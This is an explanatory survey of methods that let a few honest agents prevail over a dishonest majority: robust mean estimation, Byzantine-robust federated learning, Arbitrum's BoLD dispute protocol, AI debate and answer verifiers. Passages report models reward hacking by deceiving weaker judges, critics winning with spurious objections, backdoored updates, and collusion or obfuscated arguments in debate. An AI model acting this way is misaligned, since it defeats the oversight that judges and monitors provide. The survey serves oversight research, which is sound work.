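- Of n data points, αn come independently from the distribution of interest. The others can be anything, and the attacker may choose them after seeing the honest ones.
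- The honest data has a variance of at most σ² in every direction.
- n is at least d/α, where d is the number of coordinates in each data point.

The learner can then return a list whose length is at most on the order of 1/α. With a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as αn grows, at least one candidate lies within a distance on the order of

σ√(log(2/α)/α)

of the true average.

In the example, d is 10,000 and α is 0.1, so the learner needs 100,000 photographs, which is the number the agents send. The best candidate is about 5.5σ from the true average, ignoring the constant factor. If each pixel varies independently by about σ, a single honest photograph is about 100σ away, because the differences in 10,000 pixels add up. A learner who knew which agents were honest could average their 10,000 photographs and get within about σ of the true average. If σ is ten brightness levels,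 an error of 5.5σ is about half a level per pixel, which is probably good enough for the factory.

The same paper has a more general theorem for learning by minimising a loss, a measure of how badly a model fits the data. Each data point's loss must be κ-strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at a rate of at least κ in every direction. S bounds how much the honest points' gradients (the slopes of their losses) vary together in any one direction. For any ε up to ½, the learner can return a list of at most 1/((1 − ε)α) candidates, one of which is within a distance on the order of (S/κ)√(log(2/α)/(αε)) of the best model. With α = 0.1, lowering ε from ½ to 0.1 cuts the maximum number of candidates from 20 to 11 but more than doubles the error bound.

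The algorithm first gives every photograph its own estimate of the average and requires all the estimates to lie within a small ellipsoid. Forgeries can influence the estimates for honest photographs only by changing the ellipsoid's shape, and the algorithm detects and removes those that change it much. It then groups the remaining estimates into clusters, repeats the procedure within each cluster, and returns one candidate per cluster. Forgeries that resemble the honest photographs can shift the result only a little, and very different ones end up in separate clusters.

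### Choosing from the list

The factory can now photograph a few boards itself. Charikar and colleagues use the term "semi-verified learning" for learning from a large untrusted dataset and a small verified one. They expect on the order of log m verified points to be enough to choose among m candidates, so a handful should be enough for 20 candidates.

So few trusted photographs are enough because each comparison involves only one direction. Suppose a false candidate is 50σ from the accurate one. A trusted photograph is about 100σ from the true average, but along the line between the two candidates it is typically off by only about σ, so it falls clearly on the accurate candidate's side of the halfway point. If a false candidate is so close to the accurate one that a trusted photograph could be nearer to either, choosing the wrong one does little harm.

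The learner uses the trusted photographs to choose a candidate but not to improve it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that semi-verified learners inherited the large errors of earlier lists, and that the best way to combine trusted and untrusted data was still an open question.

The theorem is also less useful for a simple linear classifier. Charikar and colleagues note that the theorem's error bound is then so loose that a model which ignores its input would satisfy it. The theorem does not apply to neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

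### Scoring each update

Hospitals often cannot pool patient records, but they can train a shared neural network through federated learning. In each round, a server sends out the current model, and each hospital uses its own records to calculate an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates and applies the average to the model. A single dishonest hospital can move the average as far as it likes in any direction by sending a large enough update.

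A server with a few trusted examples can test the updates first. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, gave each update u the score

L(x) − L(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²,

where x is the current model, L is its loss on the trusted examples, γ is the step size and ρ is a small constant. An update scores well if it reduces the loss without changing the model much. The server discards the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It must choose b at least as large as the number of dishonest workers, so with 100 agents it would have to discard 90.

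Dishonest updates can still be among the ten that remain, but a dishonest update can displace an honest one only by scoring at least as well on the trusted examples. The server draws these examples after the updates arrive, so attackers cannot tailor their updates to them.

Xie and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 12 of 20 workers faulty. When the faulty workers sent reversed updates, Zeno was the only method in the comparison that kept training from collapsing. It used four trusted examples per round, and in a separate test with eight faulty workers, one was enough.

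In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server calculates its own update from about 100 trusted examples. Each hospital's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales all updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score. The final model misclassified 4% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset when 60% of the contributors mounted an attack designed against this method, the same error rate as plain averaging with no attack. In a version of the task with unevenly distributed digits, training on the trusted examples alone gave an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

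Cao and colleagues also proved an error bound that holds for any number of dishonest contributors. The bound assumes a strongly convex loss and trusted examples from the same distribution as the honest data. After long training, the bound on the remaining error grows with the number of parameters and shrinks only with more trusted examples, so it guarantees little for a large network with 100 trusted examples.

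A cosine score can also give dishonest updates as much weight as honest ones, which matters when there are many attackers. If honest updates have a cosine of 0.3 with the server's update, a dishonest update can match that score and still have a component with 95% of its length in a harmful direction perpendicular to the server's. If 90 of 100 updates are like this, they receive 90% of the total weight.

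### Recent results with dishonest majorities

In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) developed Bant, which combines both kinds of score. The server measures how much each update reduces the loss on the trusted examples. Each worker's weight depends on this reduction and on the worker's earlier ones, and the server ignores any update that does not reduce the loss in the current round. Counting earlier reductions keeps an honest worker from losing all its influence after one unlucky update.

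Their guarantee requires only one honest worker, but the number of rounds it needs grows with the ratio of all workers to honest ones. With ten honest agents among 100, it needs up to ten times as many rounds. A second version, AutoBant, removes this factor by searching for the combination of updates that most reduces the trusted loss. Molodtsov and colleagues also found an error in the convergence proof for Zeno. The server uses the trusted examples to choose the updates, so the new model's loss on those examples is a biased estimate of its true loss.

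The methods were tested on heart recordings from five hospitals, each with 10,000 to 20,000 records. The server's trusted data was 100 recordings from a separate public collection. The table shows how well the models detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The score is the square root of the product of two numbers: the share of patients with the condition whom the model detects and the share of patients without it whom the model clears. SimBant is a third version that compares each hospital's predictions with the server's.

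| Attack | Ordinary training | Zeno | FLTrust | Bant | SimBant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.956 | 0.921 | 0.952 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| 3 of 5 hospitals train on false labels | 0.262 | 0.014 | 0.952 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| 4 of 5 hospitals send the honest update reversed, at half strength | 0.197 | 0.102 | 0.061 | 0.946 | 0.955 |

The last row has four dishonest hospitals for one honest one. Bant did less well there on the F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, falling from 0.830 without an attack to 0.676. SimBant's score stayed almost unchanged, at 0.783. MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where several of the researchers work, says in *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026) that the method can also catch honest mistakes, such as recordings mislabelled by poorly trained doctors.

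A follow-up method, Grad-BANT, compares the directions of updates and works with compressed ones. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with ten workers. When seven of them sent reversed honest updates, the model reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 91.0% without an attack. Zeno and FLTrust stayed near 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. But when six workers sent updates that differed only slightly from the honest average, Grad-BANT reached 53.9%, while three related trust-score methods reached 86.5 to 90.3%. Those three did worse than Grad-BANT against the reversed updates, so no method was best against every attack.

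The untrusted workers contributed most of what the model learned. Shestakov and colleagues found that training on 100 trusted images alone gave at most 28.7% accuracy. Adding ten workers, six of them training on false labels, raised peak accuracy to 84.4%, but it fell to 68.3% by the end of training. With 1,500 trusted images, accuracy peaked at 84.0% and stayed there.

None of these tests had nine dishonest workers for each honest one. The guarantees cover that ratio, but under them training can be slower, and differences between the honest workers' data can cause errors.

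### Learners who test on their own data

Agents can do without a common trusted sample if each has reliable data of its own. Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, studied users who each need a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes. Suppose companies want to recognise fraudulent emails. They receive different kinds of mail, but honest companies would all label the same message in the same way. Qiao's algorithm works as follows:

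1. It collects labelled examples from every company and finds a classifier that fits all the examples from at least 90% of them.
2. It tests this classifier on fresh examples from each company. Companies for which it works well keep it and leave the search.
3. The remaining companies repeat the process. Very probably, at least half of them leave in each round.
4. Once dishonest companies might make up more than a tenth of those remaining, the algorithm trains a separate classifier for each, using only that company's examples.

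If ten of 10,000 companies are dishonest, fewer than 100 companies remain after at most seven rounds, and only these need a full training set of their own. In general, n companies with a dishonest share of η need at most on the order of ηn + ln n times as much data as one company, provided n is not large compared with the complexity of the classifiers. If each company trained separately, they would need n times as much.

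With 90 dishonest companies among 100, the algorithm goes straight to step 4. The honest companies still get accurate classifiers, but working together doesn't reduce the number of labeled examples they need. Qiao proved that in the worst case every algorithm needs a number of examples at least proportional to ηn, because each dishonest company can imitate an honest one with unusual mail and different labels.

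The companies also cannot require a single shared classifier. Suppose only two companies receive a certain kind of message, and one labels it fraudulent while the other labels it genuine. Nobody can tell from the other companies' data, however much there is, which of the two is lying, so a shared classifier may mislabel the honest company's messages.

Even when few companies are dishonest, the first step can take an impractical amount of computing, because the algorithm may have to try exponentially many groups of companies. Qiao conjectured that no fast algorithm can save much data once the number of dishonest companies grows with the total number of companies.

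### Trusted data that does not match the task

A trusted sample must cover the cases that matter. Shestakov and colleagues trained with 1,500 trusted images while six of ten workers used false labels. Turning the trusted images grey had little effect, and accuracy still reached 83.1%. When the trusted images covered only five of the ten classes, accuracy peaked at 82.8% but ended at 63.6%. When they covered only two, accuracy never exceeded 16%.

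The same problem can shut out honest contributors. Suppose the trusted heart recordings all come from adults, and one honest hospital treats children. An update that improves the model for children may make it slightly worse for adults, in which case Bant would ignore it. When Shestakov and colleagues distributed the classes and the number of images very unevenly among the workers, overall accuracy fell from 91.0% to 84.2% without an attack, and from 82.7% to 66.9% when seven of ten workers sent reversed updates. They did not measure how individual workers fared.

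*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) proposes calculating FLTrust's scores separately within groups of contributors that have similar data, so a children's hospital would be compared with other children's hospitals. But every group needs a reliable server and suitable trusted data. List-decodable learning is another way to avoid excluding unusual groups, because a large enough group whose data is clearly different gets its own candidate on the list. Its members could find that candidate by testing the list on their own data, much as in Qiao's algorithm.

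Weighting contributors by how much data they hold can also let a dishonest minority prevail. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), which tests defences on data from real hospitals, points out that how much dishonesty a majority-based method can tolerate then depends on the share of the data held by dishonest hospitals, not on the number of those hospitals. One dishonest hospital with 60% of the records could outweigh four honest ones.

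### Behaviour that the sample never triggers

A backdoor makes a model behave normally except when its input contains a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. A dishonest worker can train on correct examples and add others that have the trigger and a false label. The resulting update may reduce the loss on the trusted examples as much as an honest update would, and so receive a high weight. Even if the trigger appeared by chance in one of every 10,000 ordinary images, a trusted sample of 100 images would have only about a 1% chance of including it.

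Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against backdoors with 20% of contributors dishonest. The trigger worked on at most 3% of target inputs, compared with up to 100% under plain averaging. But the attackers had multiplied their updates by the number of contributors to dominate the average, and FLTrust cancels this advantage by rescaling every update. The test therefore shows little about a dishonest majority that sends backdoored updates of normal size.

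More recent defences against backdoors still depend on an honest majority. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) gives the server a small clean dataset for further training, but it assumes that most contributors are honest, and its tests include at most eight dishonest contributors out of 20. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) also requires fewer than half to be dishonest, and describes this as a standard assumption in the field.

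## Disputes that one honest challenger can win

A trusted sample of 100 images will probably miss a trigger that appears in one of every 10,000 images. Someone who knew about the trigger could show the server an image that contains it. Several methods depend on this kind of help. In them, two parties make conflicting claims, each looks for the other's mistakes, and a referee with little time checks only the point where they disagree.

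### Halving a disputed computation

Suppose the operator needs the result of a program that takes a trillion steps, but can check only a few of those steps. All 100 agents run the program. The ten honest agents report the right result, and the ninety dishonest ones report a wrong one.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum studied this problem from 2011 onwards under the name refereed delegation of computation. In its basic setting, a weak referee has several powerful helpers, one of whom is honest. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) traces this setting to work by Feige and others in the 1980s.

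An eight-step program illustrates the method. It starts with the number 1, and each step doubles the number and adds 1. Agent A reports a final result of 511, and agent B reports 503. The table shows the number each agent would give for every step.

| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 |
| Agent B | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 125 | 251 | 503 |

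The referee does not see this table. It asks both agents for the number after step 4, and both say 31, so the dispute concerns steps 5 to 8. They give different numbers for step 6, which leaves steps 5 and 6. Both say 63 for step 5, so only step 6 is left. The referee calculates step 6 itself, gets 127, and knows that B's result is false.

The disputed stretch always begins with a number that both agents accept and ends with one they disagree on. Once it is a single step long, the agents agree on the step's input but not its output, and an honest agent's output is correct. B can lie about the numbers in between, but this only changes which of its false steps the referee checks. Doubling the length of the program adds one round, so a trillion steps take about 40 rounds.

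In a real program, the state after each step includes the whole memory, which may be too large to send, so the agents send hashes instead. They calculate these with a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it and the top one covers everything. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) explains how an agent can prove what a single entry contains by sending only the hashes along the path to it. For the last step, the referee needs only the few entries that the step uses.

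Honest agents must get identical results at every step. If two machines round numbers differently, one honest agent can lose to another. A language model that picks its words at random is suitable only if all the agents use the same random numbers.

### Why one honest agent is enough

The operator can pick any two agents with different results, settle their dispute, remove the loser, and repeat until the remaining agents agree. An honest agent never loses, and each dispute removes at least one dishonest agent, so the operator needs at most 90 disputes, with about 3,600 questions and 90 checked steps. One honest agent would be enough among a million, so the safe ratio has no upper limit.

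Each honest agent has to defend the right result itself, because it cannot tell which other agents are honest. Grouping the agents by result and letting one speak for each group would be quicker, but a dishonest agent could report the right result, become its group's speaker, and lose on purpose.

### Arbitrum's week-long challenge

This problem has arisen in practice on blockchains, which are public records that many computers maintain together. Calculating on a blockchain is expensive, so services called optimistic rollups do the calculations elsewhere and post the results to the blockchain. Each result stands unless somebody challenges it in time. Arbitrum, a large rollup, posts its results to the Ethereum blockchain. A program on Ethereum referees any dispute, so Ethereum is the trusted component.

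Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024) describe in *BoLD* the halving method that Arbitrum first used, which they consider close to that of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum. Each party could take part in only one dispute at a time. An attacker with N identities could use one to post a false result and the other N − 1 to support the true one. These accomplices would then dispute the false result one after another, each losing as slowly as the rules allowed. This would delay the outcome by about 2N challenge periods. At 6.4 days per period, 90 dishonest parties could delay a result for more than three years.

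Arbitrum therefore allowed only a fixed group of well-known parties to take part. Running all the disputes at once would have prevented the delay, but ten honest parties facing ninety dishonest ones would have had to fight 900 disputes and put down ten separate deposits.

BoLD, which replaced this system on 12 February 2025, has parties commit at the start to a hash of the calculation's whole history, not only its result. Each of the referee's questions then has only one possible answer, so an accomplice cannot lose on purpose by giving a false midpoint, which would not match the commitment. Because the dispute is now between claims rather than parties, anyone can make the next move for the true claim, and honest parties can build on each other's moves without trusting one another. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a similar system in which the referee checks each answer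 during the halving.

Disputes over many false claims run side by side, so extra claims do not add to the delay. The Arbitrum Foundation's *AIP*, the proposal to adopt BoLD, gives a maximum delay of about 15 days, made up of two challenge periods of about 6.4 days each, a two-day grace period and a little time for calculation. The moves take only hours, but the challenge periods are much longer because an attacker may censor honest moves, keeping them off Ethereum. Alvarez and colleagues allow for about a week of censorship.

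The grace period gives a committee called the Security Council two days to intervene if the program the referee uses to verify the last step has a serious bug.

### What it costs to defend the truth

Anyone who posts a result must deposit 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $7 million in April 2025. Further deposits of 555 and 79 ether are due as a dispute moves to smaller parts of the calculation. Honest parties get their deposits back, and dishonest ones lose theirs. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ*, honest parties would have to put up about $100 million to defeat a $1 billion attack.

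The size of the deposit involves a trade-off, which Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, works out for a simplified version of BoLD. Let T be the attacker's budget, B the deposit and P the cost of refuting one false claim. The attacker can afford T/B false claims, so the defenders need at most

(T/B)P + B.

A higher deposit means fewer false claims to refute, but it ties up more of the defenders' money. If the attacker's budget is T and each claim costs P to refute, the defenders need the least money in total, 2√(TP), when the deposit B is √(TP). With a budget of 3 million ether and a cost of 1.3 ether per claim, the deposit is about 2,000 ether and the defenders need about 4,000, roughly 1/750 of what the attacker spends. Under a rival system called Dave, the defenders' cost grows more slowly, with the logarithm of the attacker's budget, but eight false claims can extend a dispute from 7 days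 to 12.

So one honest party can win against any number of dishonest ones, as long as they don't have too much more money than it does.

The rollup could also attach a cryptographic proof to every result, so that no challenger is needed to show the result is right. Shoup estimates that this could cost up to $14 million a year. Relying on disputes instead costs almost nothing as long as nobody lies.

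### Choosing the better model with one test

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, October 2025, revised March 2026) extends refereed computation to questions that no calculation can answer. Suppose a laboratory has two models that predict how proteins interact and wants to know which is more accurate. To test a prediction, it has to make the proteins and photograph them under an electron microscope, which is slow and expensive. Two helpers have better equipment, and at least one of them is honest.

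In the simplest version, the laboratory draws proteins at random and asks both helpers for the two models' predictions and the true interactions. If the reports match, they must be right. If they differ, the laboratory checks one disputed value and from then on believes the helper who was right. A single check is enough because an honest helper's reports contain no errors.

Suppose the laboratory accepts an error rate up to 10% higher than the better model's, plus one percentage point. Ignoring constant factors, it needs about 10,100 proteins, and the helpers have to establish the truth for about 101 of them. The laboratory itself runs at most one experiment. With 100 helpers, ten of them honest, it would run at most 90 experiments, because each experiment on a disputed value would expose at least one of the 90 liars.

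Random samples help little when both models are very accurate. If one model errs on one input in a billion and the other on two in a billion, a sample of 10,100 inputs will almost certainly contain no errors. The laboratory has to limit its checks to inputs on which the models disagree, and it needs the helpers to find them. A dishonest helper could offer only disagreements that favour the worse model.

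Canetti and colleagues solve this by halving again. One helper states how many inputs the models disagree on in total, and how many of these are in each half of the list of possible inputs. If the total is false, the number for at least one half must also be false, and the other helper points out a false one. They repeat this with that half until one input is left, which the laboratory checks. The helpers then swap roles. A trillion possible inputs take 40 rounds, as in the computation.

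With reliable counts, the laboratory can draw a disagreement at random. If there are 1,000, it picks a random number, say 700, asks for the 700th on the list, and uses another count to confirm that 699 come before it. It then compares the models on a random sample of about 1 + 1/ε² disagreements. With high probability, the model it chooses has an error rate at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. If ε is 0.1 and the better model errs once in a billion inputs, the chosen one errs at most 1.1 times in a billion. When some errors are worse than others, the guaranteed factor becomes 3 + ε. With only one helper, the laboratory would have to test almost every possible input to match this guarantee.

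To count the disagreements exactly, the helpers may have to run both models on every possible input, and each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of inputs. Forty features give about a trillion inputs, and a hundred give too many to run. Canetti and colleagues proved that, if certain well-known logic problems are as hard as researchers believe, no general method can avoid this work, even if the helpers can read the models' code. The work becomes manageable in special cases, such as when each model depends on only a few known features.

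### Debate before a weaker judge

Many questions about an AI system's work, such as whether a research plan is sound, can't be settled by an exact calculation or experiment. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model judges who is right. The debaters gain only by winning, and the judge decides the answer, whereas in a discussion the agents settle on one among themselves.

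*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The model traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes one step, and they end up arguing over which version of a software library is installed. The judge can look this up without understanding the rest of the program.

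*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the 2018 work as proving that, with perfect play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE while the judge does only a modest amount of work. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an impossibly long time. The judge is like someone who could never work out the best strategy in a complicated board game but can still see who has won at the end.

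But perfect play assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In refereed computation, an honest agent has run the whole program and knows its state at every midpoint, but an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is.

Suppose debater A claims that a 270-digit product of two large primes is itself prime. A divides all the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. B can show with a quick test that the number is not prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But to find out which, B would have to factor the number. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also arose unintentionally in earlier experiments.

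Prover-estimator debate changes the honest debater's task. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether she thinks Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until a person judges the last one. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns points in proportion to its size. If one of q claims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 1/q probability of being false. Alice cannot find a large error in these estimates, so her obfuscated argument earns very little.

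Bob could also defeat an honest Alice by calling many of her claims slightly doubtful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her to use a stable argument. In a stable argument, if each supporting claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. An argument that depends on a long chain of exact steps is not stable, so the judge will reject it even if it is correct. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

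*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a conclusion, and names 66 that she says do. If most do not, she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by picking one at random. If she names only 50, a single false claim could change the result, and Bob would have only a one in 50 chance of picking it. He then wins by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

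The claims about single papers may need supporting claims of their own. If each claim has 99 supporting claims, there are 970,299 claims at the third level. Each attempt still gives Bob at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one there, so about 300 attempts give him a 99% chance. The number of attempts needed grows with ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that uses human judgement only as a source of answers can do substantially better. They also showed that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the 2025 protocol Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's.

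All these proofs assume that the judge answers the last question correctly.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over little-known scientific and technical developments, one for a true statement and the other for a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate, and the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve. A weighted vote among several judges was more accurate than single judges, and its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

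AI judges gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Even in their best result, human judges got about one verdict in three wrong.

Style can also sway judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with generated debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or first impressions, without adding false facts. Among 369 judges, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debater would probably have less effect, but a model trained to win would look for such tricks.

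In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model write a program or solve a logic puzzle and another criticise the answer, while a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Compared with letting the first model defend its answer without a critic, debate clearly improved the verdicts in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly treated the objections as testimony instead of checking them. Rebuttals after the first critique added almost nothing.

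The models in those experiments had not been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics, with a weaker model judging its solutions to set its rewards. Without a critic, the model learned to deceive the judge. Well before the end of training, nearly all its solutions contained remarks that imitated the judge or a critic, and its accuracy fell while its rewards rose. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but accuracy also stayed at that level, which matters when nobody has the true answers needed to tell when to stop training.

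The critic learned to deceive as well. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to 150 words. They also report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues raised accuracy, but that its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

### An exact check and a fallible judge

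Checking a single step of arithmetic has a false-pass rate of zero, so an honest agent can win any number of disputes in a row. If the judge is right only 99% of the time, an honest agent that has to win against 90 dishonest ones in turn has about a 40% chance of winning every dispute. For a 99% chance, the judge could be wrong in only about one dispute in 9,000. Asking several judges helps if they make different mistakes, but the same style of argument may mislead all of them.

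An honest challenger must also be present. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) points out that checking a rollup's results may take little effort, but assuming that somebody else has checked them takes even less. If everyone reasons like this, nobody checks. Arbitrum's adoption proposal would pay parties that post results roughly the interest they could earn elsewhere on their deposits. The operator of the 100 agents could occasionally submit a false result on purpose to see whether any agent objects.

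The challenger must be able to find the mistake and afford the dispute. In a rollup, the challenger needs a computer and a deposit, which several parties can fund together. In a debate, the challenger needs to understand the work better than the judge does. If only the model that wrote an argument can follow it, nobody can challenge it.

The challenger must also be able to present its case. An attacker could pay the people who assemble Ethereum's blocks to leave out the challenger's moves. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) studies this attack on BoLD, where an honest party may need to make about 60 moves and about $10 billion could be at stake. The word limit in Kenton and colleagues' experiment is a milder restriction that kept the critic from overwhelming the judge, but it may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

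### When both sides collude

If two dishonest parties agree on a false claim, the referee sees no dispute and checks nothing. When the operator picks two of the 100 agents at random, both are dishonest 81% of the time. The operator would have to pick 36 agents for a 99% chance of including an honest one, and 91 to be certain. The safest choice is to let all 100 agents object to a claim.

Dishonest parties can also stage a dispute. One posts a false claim, and the other attacks a true part of it and loses, so the claim appears to have passed a test. This does not work in BoLD, because any honest party can still post the true result. It can work in a debate with two fixed debaters, because nobody else can object.

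Large rewards for challengers can make staged disputes profitable. If Arbitrum gave the winner the loser's whole deposit, an attacker could take both sides of a dispute and recover its own deposit. Arbitrum therefore gives defenders only 1% of the money it confiscates in challenges.

AI debaters are often copies of the same model, which could make collusion easier. Training works against collusion by rewarding each side for the other's loss. Kenton and colleagues partly tested this by instructing the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. After training with a weakened judge, the solver ignored its instructions and became about as accurate as in an ordinary debate, although the critic kept inventing errors. But each side still gained by defeating the other, so the test does not show what would happen if two models were willing to give up their rewards to help each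 other.

Even debaters who make only true statements may have other aims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that what they write in the transcript can still disclose information that it should not. A judge who looks only for false statements would miss such disclosures.

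## Tests and proof checkers for AI answers

A referee who can check only one step of an answer needs a challenger to point out the faulty step. If the operator can test the whole answer, no challenger is needed. For example, a computer can run a program on sample inputs or check a proof line by line. One honest agent with the right answer may then be enough to prevail over a dishonest majority. The reliability of the result depends on how often the test passes wrong answers, how often it rejects right ones, and how many attempts the dishonest agents get.

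### Why more votes do not help

Voting among a model's answers removes errors due to chance but not those the model makes regularly. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered other answers the rest of the time. In a sample of ten answers, the right one gets more votes than the common wrong one about 28% of the time. In a sample of 1,000, this happens less than once in 10,000 tries, because each answer's share of the votes gets close to how often the model gives it.

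With a perfect check, the right answer has to appear only once. Ten answers from the same model include it 97% of the time.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, measured how much a perfect check would improve on a majority vote. They used four sets of test questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and drew 100 answers to each question from Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. Single answers were right 68.4% of the time, and majority votes 72.2%. A perfect check would have reached 91.9%. For about one question in five, the right answer was among the 100 but lost the vote.

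Some answers, such as programs, cannot be chosen by vote, because two correct programs may have hardly a line in common. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore used voting for mathematics and physics problems but picked programs by score or by a model's judgement.

### How a passed check changes the odds

Most checks are imperfect. Suppose honest agents always answer correctly, and the operator picks one of the 100 agents at random and tests its answer. The test passes correct answers with probability p = 0.9 and wrong ones with probability q = 0.01.

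In 1,000 such picks, about 100 answers are right and 900 are wrong. Of the right ones, 90 pass. Of the wrong ones, 9 pass. The odds that an answer is right were 1 to 9 before the test, and for an answer that passes they are 90 to 9, or 10 to 1. In general,

odds after a pass = odds before × p/q.

Statisticians call p/q the likelihood ratio. In the example, a passing answer is more likely right than wrong if p/q is above 9. For 95% confidence that the answer is right, the odds must be at least 19 to 1, so p/q must be at least 19 × 9 = 171.

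| True-pass rate p | False-pass rate q | p/q | Odds after a pass | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 180 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 50 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |

The formula also implies that a passing answer is more likely right than wrong when there are fewer than p/q dishonest agents per honest one. If p/q = 90, that limit is 90, but it drops to 4.7 for 95% confidence that the answer is right.

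The false-pass rate matters more than the true-pass rate here. Raising p from 0.9 to 1 increases the ratio by a ninth, while halving q doubles it. But if p is low, the operator may end up with no answer. The test in the last row, for example, rejects three right answers out of four.

A second test multiplies the odds again if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two independent tests, each with p/q = 90, would bring the odds to 900 to 1. Running the same test twice may add nothing. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a model to judge solutions to competition mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 94.5%. When they asked it about each solution up to 64 times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose to 97.5% and then levelled off. They attribute the remaining errors to a bias in the model that further attempts cannot remove.

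### Repeated attempts

A dishonest agent whose answer fails a check can submit another. If each wrong answer has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

If each of the 90 dishonest agents sends one wrong answer, an average of 0.9 wrong answers pass, compared with nine right answers from the honest agents. With ten attempts per dishonest agent, an average of nine wrong answers pass, so a passing answer is as likely to be wrong as right. With 100 attempts, 90 pass, and only one passing answer in 11 is right. Allowing k attempts has the same effect as multiplying the number of dishonest agents by k, so the safe ratio falls from p/q to p/(qk).

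An operator can run into the same problem with a single honest model. Suppose only one in 1,000 of its answers to a hard question is right, and the operator keeps asking until an answer passes. This takes about 92 answers on average, and the one that passes is right only 8% of the time.

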